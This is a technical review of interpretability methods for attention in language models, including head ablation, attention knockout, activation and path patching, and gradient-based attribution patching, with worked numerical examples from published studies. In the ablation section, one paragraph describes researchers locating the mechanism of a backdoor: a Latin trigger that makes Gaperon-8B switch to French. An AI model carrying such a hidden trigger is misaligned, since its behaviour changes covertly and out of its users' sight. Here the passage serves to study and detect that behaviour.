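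AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), predicts which parts of the input influenced a particular answer. The training targets come from interventions. For each training example, the method deletes random sets of tokens and measures how the deletion affects the model's generated text. It then learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head so that a weighted sum of attention approximates these effects:

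$$\text{influence of source } k \approx \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar a^{h}_{k}$$

Here $\bar a^{h}_{k}$ is head $h$'s average weight from the answer to source $k$. Suppose one head gives 0.6 to source A and 0.1 to source B, and a second head gives 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B. The plain averages are 0.35 for A and 0.20 for B, so A seems more important. If the learned coefficients are 0.1 for the first head and 2 for the second, the scores become 0.26 for A and 0.61 for B, so B seems more important.

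Once AT2 has its coefficients, it needs no further deletions for a new answer. Its scores were about as reliable as those of methods that repeat the deletions for every example, and it was several times more efficient. It also worked in cases where the plain average over heads and layers was quite inaccurate. The tests covered sources in the prompt and the model's own intermediate reasoning. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, removing the sources AT2 rated unimportant improved the answers across models.

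This explains much of the poor record of averaged maps. The weights contain information about influence, but it is spread over heads of very different importance, and an average counts them all equally.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason about images. It averages each head's attention from a span of reasoning to a region of the image, and uses these averages as features to learn to predict the effect of blocking that region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 features for each pair of span and region. The training examples include only cases where the model's final answer was correct, so the attributions could be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones a user most wants to trace.

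### Why successful prediction leaves the mechanism open

A low lookback ratio in unsupported answers could have several causes. The heads might fail to retrieve information from the document, and the model might then answer without that information. Or the MLPs might first supply an answer learned in training, and later heads might then stop attending to the document. Forcing more attention to the document could help in the first case but might do nothing in the second. Both cases would produce the same ratios and the same classifier. Guided generation doesn't distinguish them, because it selects among finished continuations and never changes the attention within a run.

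AT2 has a firmer causal basis because it learns from the effects of deleting sources. Those deletions measure a source's total effect on the answer, but not the effect of any individual head. If two heads always attend to the same source and only one copies anything useful, the training data can't distinguish them, so AT2 might give the coefficient to the wrong head and still predict the effect of every deletion correctly. Its scores therefore estimate which sources matter but don't identify the heads responsible.

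Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared attention with interventions in the same model, a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version usually followed the name. They used attention knockout to find the layers in which the model reads the names, and switched off single heads to find which ones mattered. Average attention to the names was a fair guide to which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73) but not to which heads did (0.01), so choosing heads by their attention weight would have worked about as well as choosing them at random.

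## Removing heads and blocking attention between positions

Khan and colleagues used two common ways of testing attention by removal. They switched off single heads, which removes everything a head adds to the residual stream, and blocked links between positions, which stops one position from attending to another. If the output changes, the model was using that head or link, but an unchanged output is less conclusive because other parts of the model may supply the same information.

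### Removing a whole head

Because the model adds the heads' outputs together, an experimenter can replace one head's output and let the rest of the model run as usual. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many texts, and resampled ablation with the head's output from a run on another text.

The choice of ablation method can change the result. Suppose a head's output is (5, 1) on half of all texts and (5, −1) on the other half, and the text under test gives (5, 1). Only the second number depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both numbers, but later components received the 5 on every text in training, so the model may fail because the 5 is missing. Mean ablation substitutes (5, 0), which keeps the 5 but is a vector the head never produces. Resampled ablation might substitute (5, −1), which is a normal output for this head, but it brings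 in information from the other text that may change the model's answer. Averaging results over many replacement texts helps reduce this effect.

Kulumba and colleagues used a method similar to resampled ablation. The developers of Gaperon-8B had trained it to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin trigger. To ablate a component, the researchers replaced its activation with the one from a run in which random noise had overwritten the trigger's embeddings. Ablating the last position's residual stream at any layer eliminated the switch to French, but it also harmed the model's other abilities. When the researchers restored one head at a time in the noisy run, no head recovered more than about 3 percent of the trigger's effect. The top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 percent, so someone who ablated Gaperon's heads one by one could easily conclude, wrongly, that none of them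 mattered.

Cumulative ablation reduces this problem. The experimenter ranks all heads by some score, removes the top one, then the top two, and so on, and compares the loss at each step with the loss after removing the same number of random heads.

### Heads that resemble brain activity

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, used cumulative zero ablation to test whether the heads most similar to human brain signals are also the ones a task depends on. They studied 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, nine of them with 14 billion or fewer. The models had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where each letter stands for a word and the correct next word is B. In an earlier experiment, people had completed the same patterns with icons while researchers recorded their brain signals (EEG) and eye movements.

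Each head received three scores. The brain score measures how closely the similarities between a head's outputs for the eight patterns match those between people's frontal EEG signals. The patching score estimates how much a head's normal output would help the model find the right answer when the pattern in the prompt is scrambled. The concept score measures whether a head gives similar outputs for the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols.

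Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.017 across models and never exceeded 0.077. The ablations agreed:

| Heads removed in order of | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

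The brain-aligned heads weren't the most important ones, but removing them did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models.

Many of the brain-aligned heads attended either to the repeated items in a pattern or to the odd one out. The latter, which the researchers call novelty heads, attended to the items people looked at. Removing novelty heads did less harm on average than removing random heads, even though the odd one out is also the answer in five of the eight patterns. Heads with high patching scores also attended to the odd one out, so the position a head attended to did not show whether it was necessary for the task.

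Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with random heads is limited because the random sets matched the number of heads removed but not their layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, which is far above the mid-sized range, removing the 800 heads that best fit the novelty profile lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent. In a separate experiment on that model, removing 130 novelty heads from layers 16 to 35, chosen to match the layers of another group, lowered accuracy by 15 points. Removing about a sixth as many heads thus caused nearly twice the drop, so part of the difference between rankings may come from which layers their heads are in. The averages also include two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models that answered only 25 and 29.5 percent of questions correctly before any removal, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

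### Blocking a link between two positions

Removing a head removes its contribution from every position it reads. Attention knockout is more precise. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, where they set the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity before the softmax for each chosen pair of positions. As with the causal mask, position $i$ then gives position $j$ no weight, and the softmax divides all the attention among the positions that remain:

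$$a'_{im} = \frac{a_{im}}{1 - a_{ij}} \qquad \text{for every } m \neq j$$

In the four-position example, position 4 attends to the four positions with weights of 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08. Blocking position 1 raises the other three weights to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, which is 2.6 times their original values. The knockout therefore changes all four links, although it was meant to remove only one.

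The side effect can be larger than the effect under study. In the example, the OV circuit turned the four positions into pushes of 0.1, 1, 3 and 1 towards a particular next token. Weighted by attention, position 1 supplied only 0.06 of the head's total push of 0.90. Blocking position 1 raises the total to 2.15, mostly because position 3 then gets more weight. An experimenter who saw the output change might credit position 1 with an influence that belongs to position 3.

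Other ways of cutting the link give different results:

| Change to position 1 | Weights on positions 1 to 4 | Head's total push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61, 0.08, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Score set to minus infinity | 0, 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 2.15 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0, 0.08, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Key and value overwritten with zeros | 0.17, 0.17, 0.48, 0.17 | 1.78 |

Zeroing the weight after the softmax removes exactly what position 1 contributed and leaves the other weights unchanged. The weights then sum to 0.39, which never happens in normal operation, so the head's output may be unusually small. If the experimenter rescales the weights to sum to 1, as Serrano and Smith did in their classifiers, the result is the same as a knockout. Setting position 1's value vector to zero while keeping its key has the same effect as zeroing its weight. This blocks the same content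 as the method used by Geva and colleagues, who describe the two as equivalent, but it doesn't increase the other weights as their method does.

During text generation, an experimenter can also remove a position by deleting its entry from the cache, where the model stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. If position 1's entry is deleted, its score never enters the softmax, and the remaining weights are the same as after a knockout. But the deletion applies to every position the model processes afterwards, whereas a knockout can target one query position. Positions processed before the deletion keep the information they copied from position 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting an entry affects four heads at a time, because groups of four query heads share each key and value.

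Deleting a cache entry must also leave the position numbering unchanged. Some software infers the next token's position from the cache length, so a missing entry can shift the rotary encoding of every later query. Overwriting the entry with zeros avoids the shift, but a key of zeros has a score of 0 rather than minus infinity. Position 1 would still receive 0.17 of the attention weight, as the last row of the table shows, but would add nothing to the output.

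### How GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact

Geva and colleagues developed the method to find out how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each model, they took about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They divided each sentence into the subject ("Beats Music") and the relation (all the other words).

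In each test, they blocked attention from the last position to either the subject or the relation in a window of neighbouring layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. They moved the window through the model and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. Blocking the relation had the largest effect in the earlier layers, lowering the probability by 35 to 45 percent, while blocking the subject had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, lowering it by up to 60 percent. These are relative changes, so a fall of 60 percent would take a probability of 0.50 to 0.20.

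The last position therefore takes in the relation first and the subject later. In further tests on GPT-2, the prediction usually stayed the same when the last position could attend only to the subject's final token. When it could attend only to the first or second-to-last token, the prediction's probability fell by 50 to 100 percent. The final token is the only subject token that can attend to the whole subject. By the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 vocabulary tokens most strongly associated with its vector were related to the subject.

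To find out where that information came from, the researchers zeroed the updates that ten consecutive layers made at this position. Removing the early MLP updates reduced the share of related tokens by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for the attention updates. They concluded that early MLPs collect facts about the subject and that attention heads in later layers select the fact that matches the relation.

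The role of MLPs in factual recall varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's final token.

### Blocking links in two or three heads

Geva and colleagues blocked the chosen links in every head at once. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, blocked them in only two or three heads per model. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

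Their prompts describe a choice between two people for a role connected with a cultural item, such as the Holi festival. Options (a) and (b) each name one person's identity, and option (c) treats both people the same. In a matched prompt one identity belongs to the item's culture, as an Indian person does for Holi. The mismatched prompt replaces that identity with an unrelated one. The researchers measured how strongly a model prefers equal treatment:

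$$S = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(a) + P(b)}, \qquad \Delta S = S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mismatch}}$$

A negative ΔS means that the model is more likely to choose one of the people when one identity matches the item. The researchers call the size of this effect the binding strength. A general preference for option (c) would appear in both prompts, so it largely cancels out.

To find candidate heads, researchers trained a classifier to tell matched from mismatched prompts using only each head's attention from the identities to the item. Blocking the link from the matching identity to the item in the chosen heads reduced binding strength by 12 to 23 percent in the instruction-tuned models and by 9 to 17 percent in the base models.

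The experiment includes two controls. Blocking the link from the other, unrelated identity raised binding strength in the instruction-tuned models by 5 to 6 percent, so the loss wasn't a general result of disturbing those heads. The researchers also blocked the matching link in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times per instruction-tuned model. The average change was within 0.2 percent of zero, and none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the selected heads.

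Random heads are a fairly easy baseline to beat. The classifier selected heads for their attention from identity to item, while a random head may give that link so little weight that blocking it removes almost nothing. A harder test would compare the selected heads with unselected ones that give the link as much weight. The researchers also point out that they chose the heads for telling matched from mismatched prompts and then tested them on the same distinction. They found the same heads effective in the base models, from which they had not selected any, but the effect there was very small to begin with, at 0.04 to 0.19 compared with 0.91 to 3.45 in the instruction-tuned models.

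A graded version of the test adds some support. If $o$ is the head's normal output and $o_{\text{KO}}$ its output after the knockout, the researchers replaced it with

$$o_{\text{KO}} + \alpha\,(o - o_{\text{KO}})$$

so that α = 0 gives the knockout, α = 1 the normal model and α = 2 twice the link's usual effect. In the Mistral, Nemo and Gemma instruction-tuned models, binding strength rose steadily with α. In both versions of Llama it rose at first and then dropped substantially at α = 3.

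Blocking the links had a modest effect on the models' answers. The instruction-tuned models chose the associated identity less often on the cultural questions, by 2 to 5 percentage points, while their accuracy on culturally neutral questions rose by about a point at most. The heads also have a broader role than their name suggests. When the researchers asked directly which identity is associated with an item, the same knockout weakened the effect of the matching identity by 31 percent in instruction-tuned Llama, compared with 16 percent in the original task.

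### Attention mass and causal importance by layer

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compared attention with knockout results in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They compressed a text into one artificial embedding by adjusting the embedding's numbers until the model could reproduce the text from it alone. The texts averaged more than 1,400 tokens. Placing such an embedding before an ordinary prompt made the model worse at other tasks, even though the full prompt was still there. On HellaSwag, a test with four possible endings for each passage, accuracy fell from 62 to about 41 percent.

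The embedding also became an attention sink, receiving 20 to 60 percent of the attention in some layers, which the paper calls intermediate in one place and late in another. To test whether the model did badly because so much of its attention went to the embedding, the researchers stopped other positions from reading it, one layer at a time. In the earliest layers, blocking attention to the embedding sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the compressed text, while HellaSwag accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. In the layers where the embedding received the most attention, blocking it changed almost nothing.

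A single-layer test could miss an effect that several layers share, so the researchers also blocked layers cumulatively in both directions. When they started from the first layer, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal once the first several layers were blocked. When they started from the last layer, accuracy stayed near the lower level until the block reached the early layers. The same asymmetry appeared in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

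This is good evidence that late attention to the embedding did not cause the drop in accuracy. The embedding comes first and can attend only to itself, so its keys and values in late layers are the same whether or not other positions attended to it earlier. Blocking attention in the early layers left those keys and values available to the late heads, and accuracy still recovered. The late heads may have attended to the embedding less after the early block, because their queries would have changed. But if late attention had been lowering accuracy, blocking it directly should have helped.

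### When the content takes another route

The cumulative test worked partly because it started in the first layers, before other positions could copy from the embedding. Most knockouts leave a route by which information can still travel. In the chain from the worked example, position 2 might hold a question, position 3 might be an ordinary token after it, and position 4 might have to produce the answer.

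1. In layer 5, position 3 reads position 2 with a weight of 0.9 and carries the question's content from then on.
2. The experimenter bars position 4 from reading position 2 in every layer.
3. In layer 10, position 4 would have given position 2 a weight of 0.08. The softmax now divides that weight among the other positions, and the weight on position 3 rises from 0.22 to 0.24.
4. Position 4 reads position 3 and receives the question's content with a combined weight of 0.24 × 0.9, or 0.22.

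Before the knockout, the question reached the answer position (position 4) with a weight of 0.08 directly and 0.20 through position 3. The knockout blocks attention from position 4 to the question in all layers, but it measures only the direct link. Removing that link strengthens the path through position 3, and more than three quarters of the original total weight remains.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) ran a knockout of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. They blocked attention from the answer position to the question in all 36 layers, once with the question after the image and once with it before. They note that the question's content could still reach the answer position through the tokens in between, because those tokens had already attended to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy on 250 yes/no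 items, from baselines of 0.588 with the question last and 0.576 with the question first.

| Span the answer position cannot read | Question after image | Question before image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| Image | 0.000 | −0.096 |
| Random text of the same size | −0.008 | +0.004 |

When the question came first, blocking attention from the answer position to the question made no difference, but the model may still have used the question. All of the image tokens came after the question and could attend to it, and the researchers found that these tokens' vectors shifted towards concepts in the question. The answer position may therefore have received some of the question's content by attending to the image. The zero in the other column has the same limitation, because there the question's tokens came after the image and could pass on the image's content.

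An experimenter can close the relay by blocking more links, at a price:

| Block | Direct link | Relay | What else the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 4 cannot read 2 | Closed | Open | Nothing |
| Position 4 cannot read 2 or 3 | Closed | Closed | Position 3's own content |
| Positions 3 and 4 cannot read 2 | Closed | Closed | The question as context for position 3 |

Abhinandan and colleagues tried a block like the one in the second row. With the question first, they stopped the answer position from attending to anything after the question, and accuracy fell by 0.204 instead of 0.096, from 0.576 to about 0.37. If yes and no are equally common in the test, guessing would score 0.5, so the wider block probably damaged the model's ability to give a sensible answer as well as removing the image.

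Applying the block in the third row in every layer is nearly the same as deleting the question from the text, so it measures the question's total effect. A narrow block estimates the direct effect. The difference between the two shows roughly how much of the effect goes through intermediate positions. It isn't exact because the softmax makes the routes interact.

### Self-repair

Later components can also compensate for a removed one. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, a later layer made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Researchers often measure the compensation by comparing a component's direct effect on a token's logit with its total effect. If a head's own output adds 1.0 to the logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.4, later components have made up for 60 percent of the head's direct effect.

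Some repair occurs even when no later component changes what it does. Before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the first number determines the logit. Rescaling to length 1 turns that number into 0.60. Removing a head that supplied 1 of the 3 leaves (2, 4), which is shorter, so the first number rescales to 0.45. Dividing by the original length of 5 would have given 0.40, a loss of 0.20, so the change in rescaling offsets about a quarter of that loss.

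Self-repair makes components look less important than they are in the intact model. Floro and Benedetto did not measure it, which is one reason they treat their reductions of 9 to 23 percent as a lower bound. They did find signs of overlap between components. In three of the four instruction-tuned models, removing certain MLP neurons together with the heads had 1.4 to 1.7 times the effect of removing the heads alone, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. The amount of repair probably varies with the component and the text, so a repair percentage measured in one experiment can't be used to correct the result of another.

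### Unfamiliar states, sinks and the choice of layers

An intervention can also make a component look more important than it is. A model never encounters a head that outputs zeros, or a position that cannot attend to the start of the text, during training, so it may fail in such a state regardless of what information it has lost. For example, when Kulumba and colleagues overwrote the last position, they removed the French trigger completely, but they damaged so much else that the result provides little evidence about how the model handles the trigger in particular.

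In knockout studies, the effect of rescaling the remaining attention weights is clearest when the blocked position is an attention sink. Blocking a sink that holds 0.95 of a row multiplies every other weight by 20, so a head that normally adds almost nothing writes a large vector into the residual stream. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position usually harmed the prediction, whichever token stood there. When they repeated their experiment with the first position unblocked, the largest fall from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. In GPT-J, the fall in probability from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5 percent. A good part of the original effect was therefore unrelated to the content of the subject or the relation, although the order in which they reached the last position did not change.

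The result also depends on how many layers the window covers, because information can still pass in the layers before and after a narrow window. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 at a time, they saw no significant change. That result alone could have suggested that the last position gets no information from the relation. Wider windows produced larger drops, partly because they close more routes and partly because they do more general damage. They also make the effect harder to locate, since a peak from a nine-layer window could come from any of the nine layers. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Except in the single-layer GPT-2 test, the effect of blocking the relation always appeared in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

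### Controls for a knockout

Before measuring anything, an experimenter should confirm that the block works. Running the altered code with no links blocked should reproduce the original output. When a link is blocked, its weight should be exactly zero in the chosen heads and layers, and the row of attention weights should still sum to 1. A useful positive control is to give the model a string of random tokens followed by a copy of the same string, then block one position in the copy, in every head, from attending to the token that came next in the first string. The model should become much worse at predicting that token. If it doesn't, a null result elsewhere is only weak evidence that the blocked link is unimportant.

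The main comparison needs a control link that resembles the tested one as closely as possible. It should cover the same number of tokens at a similar distance, in the same heads and layers. It should also carry about as much attention, because the amount of attention on a blocked link determines how much the softmax strengthens the others. Attention to the first position should stay unblocked throughout, or the experimenter should block it alone to see how much damage that does.

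When the claim concerns particular heads, the random heads used for comparison should come from the same layers but from outside the groups under study. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) excludes its selected heads from each random draw and averages over several draws. For knockouts, the random heads should also have a similar attention weight on the blocked link. Choosing the heads on one set of texts and testing them on another avoids mistaking a chance pattern in the first set for a real effect. When whole heads are removed by setting their outputs to zero, repeating the test with mean or resampled outputs shows whether the zeros themselves caused the damage.

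A second task that should not need the link helps separate a specific effect from general damage. Floro and Benedetto used culturally neutral questions for this. The experimenter should measure the model's answers as well as its probabilities, because a large relative change in a small logit difference may not change any answers. If a knockout has no effect, the result supports only the claim that the model can do the task without that direct link. To show that the content itself is unnecessary, the experimenter also has to block the positions that could have passed it on.

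## Replacing attention patterns with those from another input

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value the same component computed on another input. It resembles resampled ablation, except that the experimenter chooses a second text that differs from the first in one respect, so the change in output can be attributed to that difference.

### A pair of prompts that differ in one name

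A capable model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right continuation. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. By convention, the first is called the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, although both are normal sentences. The output measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

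1. Run the clean prompt and save its internal values. Suppose LD is 3.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. Suppose LD is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one value, such as one head's output at the last position, with the saved one. Everything after it computes as usual. Suppose LD is now −1.5.

The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.25$$

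A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean answer completely. Values can also fall outside this range. For example, if the patch had moved LD to −3.6, the effect would be −0.1. The effects of different components do not have to add up to 1, because components interact.

Because of the causal mask, all positions before the changed name have identical internal values in the two runs. A patch at any of these positions must therefore have an effect of exactly 0, which provides a built-in check on the patching code.

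### Patterns, values and outputs

An experimenter can copy a head's attention weights, its values, or its output (which depends on both) from the clean run. Suppose the head reads one important position, and its effect on LD is the attention weight on that position multiplied by a quantity that depends on the value there.

| Copied from the clean run | Weight | Push per unit of weight | Head's effect on LD |
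|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Attention pattern | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Values | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Whole output | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |

Replacing the pattern alone adds 0.6, replacing the values alone adds 0.8, and replacing the whole output adds 3.8. The remaining 2.4 appears only when the head attends to the right position and the right content is there. The two runs would differ mainly in where the head attends if the pattern alone had produced nearly the full effect, or in what it copies if the values had.

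The answer depends on the choice of prompts. In the Mary and John pair, the first two names come before the changed word, so their values are the same in both runs. A head that copies one of them to the last position can differ between the runs only in its pattern. Changing the first "Mary" to "Anna" tests the values instead, since the head may then attend to the same position with the same weight but copy a different name. Someone who used only the first pair could wrongly conclude that the head's values do not matter.

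A copied pattern comes from a real run and its rows already sum to 1, so this method avoids the inflated weights that a knockout produces. It doesn't show why the pattern differs between the two inputs, but copying the queries and the keys separately narrows down the cause.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching a head's output measures its combined effect through all later components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to isolate the route from one head to another. They used it to study the task in the example, which they called indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. That model has 12 layers of 12 heads and is far smaller than a mid-sized model. It preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

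Their corrupted sentences kept the grammar but used three unrelated names. To test the route from a sending head to a receiver, such as another head's query, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run both sentences and save all activations.
2. Run the clean sentence with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs. Record what arrives at the receiver.
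3. Run the clean sentence again, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it respond. Measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads closes every route that passes through them. The researchers started with the logits as the receiver, found the heads that affected them directly, and then made those heads the receivers. In the example sentence, the heads they found work like this:

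| Type of head | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Records which name came just before |
| Duplicate-token and induction | Second "John" | First "John", or "went" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | Last position | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last position | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
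| Negative name mover | Last position | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |

The name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check what these heads copy, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through their OV circuits. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The positions the name movers attend to depend on the four S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched the paths from those heads into the name movers' queries, attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John".

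Further patches showed that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a name's position in the sentence. When the patch scrambled the name but kept the correct position of the first "John", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the correct name but reversed the positions of the two names, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong answer.

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because eight backup heads compensated for the loss. This was an early case of self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, the random removal of values during training, had caused this behavior, but McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in models trained without dropout.

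The complete circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. They left all the MLPs in place for this test, and removing the MLPs after the first layer destroyed the behaviour. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so a high score does not show that a circuit is complete.

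A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the two. Removing randomly chosen heads produced small gaps, but a search for the largest gap found one of 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit evidently leaves out some of the ways the full model does the task. Still, the account led to a correct prediction. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. In such sentences, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent when only one name was repeated.

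### How mid-sized models select an answer letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A multiple-choice question requires a model to find the right answer and then produce the letter beside it. To separate these steps, they used a simple task alongside the standard tests HellaSwag and MMLU. Its prompts state that corn is yellow, ask what colour corn is, and list four colours with letters. All the models could name the colour without the letters, so a wrong letter meant that a model had failed to connect the answer with its label.

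The two prompts in each pair contained the same question, but with the right answer beside a different letter, such as A in one and B in the other. The researchers kept only pairs that the model answered correctly both times. They copied the last position's residual stream from one run to the other, one layer at a time, and recorded the scores of all four letters.

In Olmo, copies from before layer 24 did not change the chosen letter, while copies from layer 24 onwards switched it to the other run's answer. Success in the later layers is unsurprising, because the patch replaces everything the last position has gathered, so the informative result is the layer where the switch begins. The switch also began at layer 24 on HellaSwag, with small effects at layers 22 and 23. Patching the attention and MLP outputs separately traced the switch to attention, and then to a single head in layer 24.

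Next the researchers multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens scored highest there, without changing the model's computation. The correct letter's score rose most after layers 26 and 29, so patching had revealed the choice at layers before it could be read as a letter. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters by similar amounts, and attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 separated the correct letter from the rest. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contributed noticeably.

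When the prompt used Q, Z, R and X as labels, Olmo's middle and late layers first favoured A, B, C or D, which were not in the prompt, then switched to the actual labels at layer 29. Qwen switched similarly at layer 23. The researchers then patched between prompts labelled with letters and with numbers, keeping the right answer in the same position. The effect now began at layer 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

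The evidence for the two stages is strongest in Olmo. The Llama and Qwen results were broadly similar, but the important layers differed even between models of similar size. The experiments excluded wrong answers, so they do not explain errors. The researchers also patched the whole output of the layer 24 head. Moving the right answer changes both where the head should attend and what information it reads beside each letter, so this patch can't separate the effect of the head's attention pattern from that of its values. Kamath and colleagues approached a related question in a commercial Claude model by decomposing the attention scores.

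### Estimating every patch from gradients

Patching the output of each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, one position at a time, takes 512,000 runs for a single pair of 500-token prompts. Testing patterns and values separately takes more. Patching individual MLP neurons takes far more runs still. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

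Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once. Let $n$ be an internal value in the clean run, $n'$ its value in the corrupted run, and $\mathcal{L}$ the output measure. The estimate for copying $n'$ into the clean run is

$$\hat I(n) = (n' - n)\cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

One backward pass, the calculation that developers use in training, gives the gradient on the right for every value in the model. The whole estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from $n$ to $n'$.

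The softmax often violates this assumption. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first has a score 8 higher than the second. Its attention weight is then

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} \approx 0.9997$$

and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.00034. Copying a query from the corrupted run changes the difference in scores from 8 to −2, and the weight really falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The gradient predicts a drop of 10 × 0.00034, or 0.0034, which is about 260 times too small. A head that attends sharply to one token can therefore seem unimportant even if the output depends on it.

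AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from that point on:

$$\hat I = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j}$$

If the output changes by 2 per unit of weight on the first position, the estimate is now −1.76 instead of −0.007. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less compute than two extra forward passes.

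AtP\* also corrects for direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. For example, a component with a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8 has a true total effect of 0.2. If the gradient makes the indirect effect 10 percent too large, the estimated total is 0.02. AtP\* disrupts the cancellation by repeating the backward pass with a different layer's gradient set to zero each time, then averages the absolute values of the results.

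Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, on a pair of prompts asking for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, plain attribution patching greatly underestimated the importance of many queries and keys. The exact softmax step fixed most of these errors. Across the models, plain attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than patching components one by one, in blocks, or in random subsets. AtP\* improved on it, mainly by finding a small minority of components that the plain version missed. Both methods did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated sentences. The repeated backward passes helped less when they averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair.

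The researchers use the estimates as a filter, then patch the top-ranked components individually. This removes false alarms but cannot find components the filter missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the largest missed effect. They still judge the estimates against the effect of patching one component at a time. Even a perfect estimate would understate the importance of the name movers in GPT-2 small, because the backup heads respond to a real patch too.

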